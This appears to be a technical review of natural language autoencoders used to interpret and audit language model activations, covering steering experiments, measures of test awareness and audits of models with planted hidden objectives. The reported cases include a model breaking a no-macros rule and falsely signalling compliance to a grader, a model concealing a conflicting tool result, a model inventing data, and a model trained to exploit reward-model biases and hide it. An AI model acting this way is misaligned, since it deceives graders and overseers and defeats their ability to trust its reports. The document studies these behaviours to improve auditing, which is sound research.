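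An auditor who reads more explanations is more likely to find a false mention. If each of 500 explanations independently had a 1% chance of falsely mentioning Russian, at least one would do so about 99% of the time. Repeated mentions are better evidence than a single one, provided the auditor also checks how often the NLA repeats the same idea in unrelated transcripts.

NLA text isn't entirely unprompted either, because the warm start acts as a constant prompt to say what the model is thinking. That prompt doesn't suggest Russian in particular, so the argument is stronger when the text mentions an unusual topic than when it claims the model was thinking about that topic in a certain way.

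Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also prefer NLAs to asking the target model a follow-up question, because the model might answer dishonestly or draw a new conclusion from the whole conversation. They speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation is less able to make such inferences. In Li and colleagues' inversion experiments, text rebuilt from one activation gave correct answers about half as often as text rebuilt from all of them. This supports the speculation to some extent, but still leaves the verbalizer a good deal of room to guess.

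Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five of their main NLA tests. A fairer comparison would have a model read the transcript up to the same token and write an explanation without a leading question, as Claude does for the warm start. In the Russian case, such a reader might have noticed the same faint cues in the prompt. If it had mentioned Russian as early and as often as the NLA did, the NLA's explanations would still have been a useful lead, but they would not have shown that the idea came from the activations.

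## Evidence from interventions and from auditing models

If a reader could have guessed an idea from the prompt, finding that idea in an explanation does not show that it came from the activation. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing an activation and watching what the model does, or by studying a model whose hidden contents they already know. These experiments provide the best evidence that explanations carry information about a model's processing.

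### Steering with edited text

An NLA's reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, so an experimenter can rewrite an explanation and apply the corresponding change to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues change some words in an explanation $z$ to get an edited text $z'$, reconstruct an activation from each, and take the difference:

$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z).$$

They then add this difference to the model's real activation $h$, scaled to a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of its length:

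$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

Using the difference helps because reconstruction is imperfect. Errors that affect both texts equally cancel out.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered only at the line break. When $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

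This shows that changing the activation at the line break can change the rhyme, and that the reconstructor uses "mouse" in roughly its ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because shifting the activation towards mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned.

A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, so the experimenter can't strengthen the edit until it works. This replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". The NLA for Haiku was trained at the layer where an earlier study had located the rhyme plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

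The experiment that changed "rewarded" to "penalized" avoids the problem with "mouse", because the edit changed the description of the reward, not the answer. The team steered at the end of the reward instruction, using an average over five explanations, and repeated this ten times. Every answer was still a number, and the edit produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, so general disruption of the model did not cause the effect.

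However, Opus always gives an odd number when the prompt doesn't mention a reward, so an edit that only erased the reward would have the same effect as one that made the model expect a penalty. Steering with an explanation that leaves out the reward would help distinguish these possibilities. The share of even answers also depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the experiment on Anthropic's public interface.

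### Edits in opposite directions

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested edits that should have opposite effects. Models that reason at length often write "Wait" and then check their work. Vitenko trained an NLA on the small model Qwen3-1.7B and explained its activations at paragraph breaks, where the last part of an explanation predicts what comes next. One edit replaced this prediction with a doubt, "Wait, let me double-check that," and the other replaced it with an ordinary next step in the solution.

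Vitenko applied each edit once, with $\alpha$ at 0.25, to 200 breaks of each kind. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

| What normally follows the break | No change | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| A paragraph starting with "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

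Both edits changed the model's behaviour in the direction of their text. The doubt edit produced a behaviour that was mostly absent before, which erasing information can't easily explain. But the edit contains the word "Wait", so it may have promoted that word instead of doubt itself.

The continue edit seems to do more than suppress certain words. Vitenko averaged it over 35 paragraph breaks in one solution and added the resulting direction at every paragraph break on 150 new questions. This removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with doubt and shortened the median reasoning by 55%. A direction computed without an NLA, from the average difference between activations before ordinary and "Wait" paragraphs, removed just as many but shortened the reasoning by only 27%. But when Vitenko averaged the doubt edit in the same way, the resulting direction did not add paragraphs of doubt.

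### What steering tests

Steering can expose a relabelling that leaves the reconstruction score unchanged. If an NLA had swapped the words "trademarks" and "copyright", changing "trademarks" to "copyright" in an explanation would push the model towards trademarks, and the swap would show in the model's answers. The successful edits are therefore good evidence that the reconstructor maps at least some important words to their usual meanings.

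These interventions do not show that the verbalizer's original explanation was true. Even if the rabbit was made up, a reconstructor that correctly encoded "rabbit" and "mouse" could still produce a vector that pushed the model towards mice. Vitenko acknowledges not testing whether the verbalizer's explanations were necessary, since hand-written texts might have produced a similar direction. One of the edited explanations quoted a sentence the model had never written, but the quotation was the same in both versions, so much of its effect probably cancelled out.

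The verbalizer and reconstructor may also share conventions that researchers can't detect from the model's behaviour. For example, both might associate "the model believes even numbers are rewarded" with any activation that encodes the reward instruction, so the edit would work whether or not the model held that belief. The experiment supports the explanation's mention of reward, but "the prompt rewards even numbers" might work just as well. Researchers could compare the steering results for several such wordings to see whether one works better.

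### Reading content that researchers inserted

Researchers can test the verbalizer more directly by adding something to an activation and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing built vectors for 58 concepts and added them at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model read unrelated web documents. Their NLA could name the inserted concepts, and did so more often as training continued. It was more reliable when reading layer 12 or 18 than layer 24, the layer it had been trained on.

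A verbalizer that only reconstructed the document would probably not name these concepts. But the inserted vector had the same norm as a typical activation, so it may have been much easier to detect than a concept the model represents naturally.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar test with word analogies. One example takes the activation for "Greece", subtracts the one for "Athens" and adds the one for "Baghdad". If directions in the activation have consistent meanings, an explanation of the result should mention Iraq. Across about 30,000 combinations, the released NLAs for four models named the expected word in 80–87% of explanations when the activations came from the words themselves. The explanations almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

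Some words might suggest the answer on their own, as "Baghdad" suggests Iraq. The researchers therefore ran a separate analysis of only the cases where explanations of the third word alone never mentioned the answer. In those cases, the combined vector still led to the right word 77–82% of the time. No passage produced these vectors, so the verbalizer must have responded to the vectors themselves. The test covers only single words and simple relations, though, so it doesn't show that the verbalizer can correctly describe a plan or a motive.

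### Tracing unexpected behaviour

The explanations that led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the faulty training data mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The user's message later mentioned vodka, but Opus still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word was not necessary for the switch. The explanations are also unlikely to be random inventions, because they favoured the right language in all five of the team's transcripts.

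Finding the faulty data supports the idea that the model had learned to look for signs of another language, but it does not confirm that the model believed the user was really a native Russian speaker. The same data could teach a model to detect traces of translation and prepare a Russian reply without representing anything about the user. Either would lead to early mentions of Russian.

The team also chose the five transcripts because the model had switched languages in them. Comparing them with transcripts in which similar prompts received English replies would show how well early mentions of a language predict a switch.

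In another case, Opus had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that the team had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested it had worked out the answer in advance and later returned to it instead of using the tool's result. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much SAE features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call, and it had more influence on the final answer than the feature for the tool's 492.

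This is independent evidence for a claim about processing, although it comes from one example and depends on the SAE features. It doesn't confirm everything in the explanations, which also mentioned deception, though only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph supports the account of the stored answer but does not test this interpretation.

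Bazzani and Mossing looked for a similar awareness of false answers in 62 clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible to complete. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information and did not admit it. Some explanations of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge found signs of invention in only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts, so the verbalizer was not just producing these phrases regardless of the transcript. But a model that read the transcript might also have worked out from the broken tool that the information was invented.

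### Unspoken awareness of being tested

During an audit, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros, then added a line to its code that falsely indicated it had used none. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had never mentioned a grader. No direct check can show whether the model had this thought, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns across many transcripts, focusing on whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested.

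For each transcript, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in at least one explanation. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. They then used three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects a test.

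1. They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The team treats 4% as an approximate noise floor. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested.
2. They computed a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt. Adding the vector to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
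3. They asked Claude to make the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

These results make it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random or equally often in every situation. But the noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 transcripts. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%, so scores slightly above 5% are weak evidence.

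Šekrst and Geld argue that the results would look the same if the activations encoded an artificial style or a benchmark format instead of a belief. Making a prompt more realistic changes its style as well as how likely it is to be a test. The steering vector came from a prompt that mentioned testing, so it may only have inserted that topic. One explanation that the grader counted as aware was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a science benchmark. A model could recognise this format and still believe that a student had asked the question.

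A better experiment would include prompts that look like benchmarks but come from a believable real situation, such as a student asking for help with an old exam. If explanations mentioned a test as often for these prompts as for actual benchmarks, they would probably reflect the format.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes there is a 20% chance of a test. The score depends on how many explanations they read per transcript. If each explanation independently had a 0.45% chance of mentioning a test, they would flag about 20% of transcripts by reading 50 explanations from each, and about 59% by reading 200.

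The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that gave Opus an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus said it suspected a test more often than the measure detected suspicion. Even explanations of tokens right next to these statements didn't mention the suspicion. If the explanations don't mention suspicion, that is therefore not evidence that the model believes a situation is real.

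### An audit of a hidden objective

Audits are easier to evaluate when researchers have planted the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, the reward models supposedly preferred recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

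Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as an auditor. It could talk to the modified model and, depending on the version of the experiment, could also use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its strange habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

Auditors with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA explanations linked this to known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the NLA gave no further benefit. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of strange habits the auditors found.

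The researchers had planted the objective, so they knew that the NLA had led the auditors to a true conclusion. The source of the verbalizer's information is less clear. The verbalizer started from the audited model's weights, so an activation related to chocolate might have triggered information about the study stored in those weights, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models.

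Results from different layers provide some evidence against this. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If those NLAs also started from the audited model's weights, the weights alone can't explain why only the earlier layer led to mentions of reward models. A more direct test would feed activations from an unmodified Haiku to the same verbalizer and count how often it still mentioned reward models.

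The choice of layer also limits what the result means for real audits. The team chose this layer because an earlier study of the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor investigating an unknown problem would not have this guidance, and the team would have missed the connection to reward models if it had used Anthropic's usual layer.

### Reusing a verbalizer on fine-tuned copies

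A verbalizer trained for the original model, before fine-tuning, avoids the problem of inherited knowledge. Torrielli and colleagues used such verbalizers on twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, three from each of four open models. The unchanged verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model. Torrielli and colleagues had already ruled out text reconstruction as the explanation with a comparison of identical prompts.

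The verbalizers did not depend on hints in the models' replies either. For Llama-3.3-70B, they named the word at 21% of positions in the user's message, before the model had replied, and at 15% of positions in the reply. The word itself appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts.

However, an explanation could name the word and still misdescribe the situation. When a user asked a copy that concealed "moon" for its secret word, one explanation described a quiz with trivia about the moon. When the copy that concealed "ship" was asked the same question, the explanation described a word puzzle about ships. The explanations correctly identified the concealed words, but an auditor who took them literally would look for a quiz or puzzle that did not exist.

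*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* isolates what fine-tuning changed by subtracting the original model's activation from the copy's activation at the same position:

$$\Delta_p = h_p^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_p^{\text{original}}.$$

The researchers gave this difference to the original model's verbalizer and tested copies that were each trained to conceal one of 20 words. They recovered the word for most copies, and the best positions were usually those before the user's prompt. Activations there depend only on the model and the fixed text at the start of the conversation, so the word can't have come from the user's question or from anything the model had generated.

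The researchers also checked how often the verbalizers named each secret word when explaining copies that concealed a different one. Most secret words appeared mainly in explanations of the right copy, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared in explanations of every copy. Without this comparison, an auditor might have mistaken a word that the verbalizers often produce for a copy's secret word.

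A verbalizer may stop working if training changes the model too much. The original Qwen2.5-7B NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. On the copies of Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word, but the verbalizer still recovered many of the words.

Broader changes in behaviour were harder to identify than single words. The researchers tested three copies trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. A judge scored from 1 to 5 how well each method described the training objective. The NLA averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for a method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

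The NLA explanations usually began with the type of document and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. One described a "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", which identifies the subject but does not indicate that the advice is reckless. The agent that read the explanations rarely concluded that the advice was harmful.

Success with fine-tuned copies may also not carry over to behaviour that arises without deliberate modification. Karvonen and colleagues point out that oracles, NLAs and SAEs have all helped audit specially trained models, but in their own tests none of the three improved predictions about naturally occurring behaviours. Narrow training may leave an unusually strong trace in the activations, which could explain the difference.

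Vitenko compared models that differed naturally, using the NLA for Qwen3-1.7B to explain that model's activations and, through fitted linear maps, those of two larger Qwen models. Each larger model was compared with the small one at about 960 paragraph breaks, where both had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Differences between their explanations correlated only weakly with this gap, at 0.07 to 0.19. The explanations mostly described the text that both models had processed. However, the maps and the small NLA lost a good deal of information, so an NLA trained for the larger models might do better.
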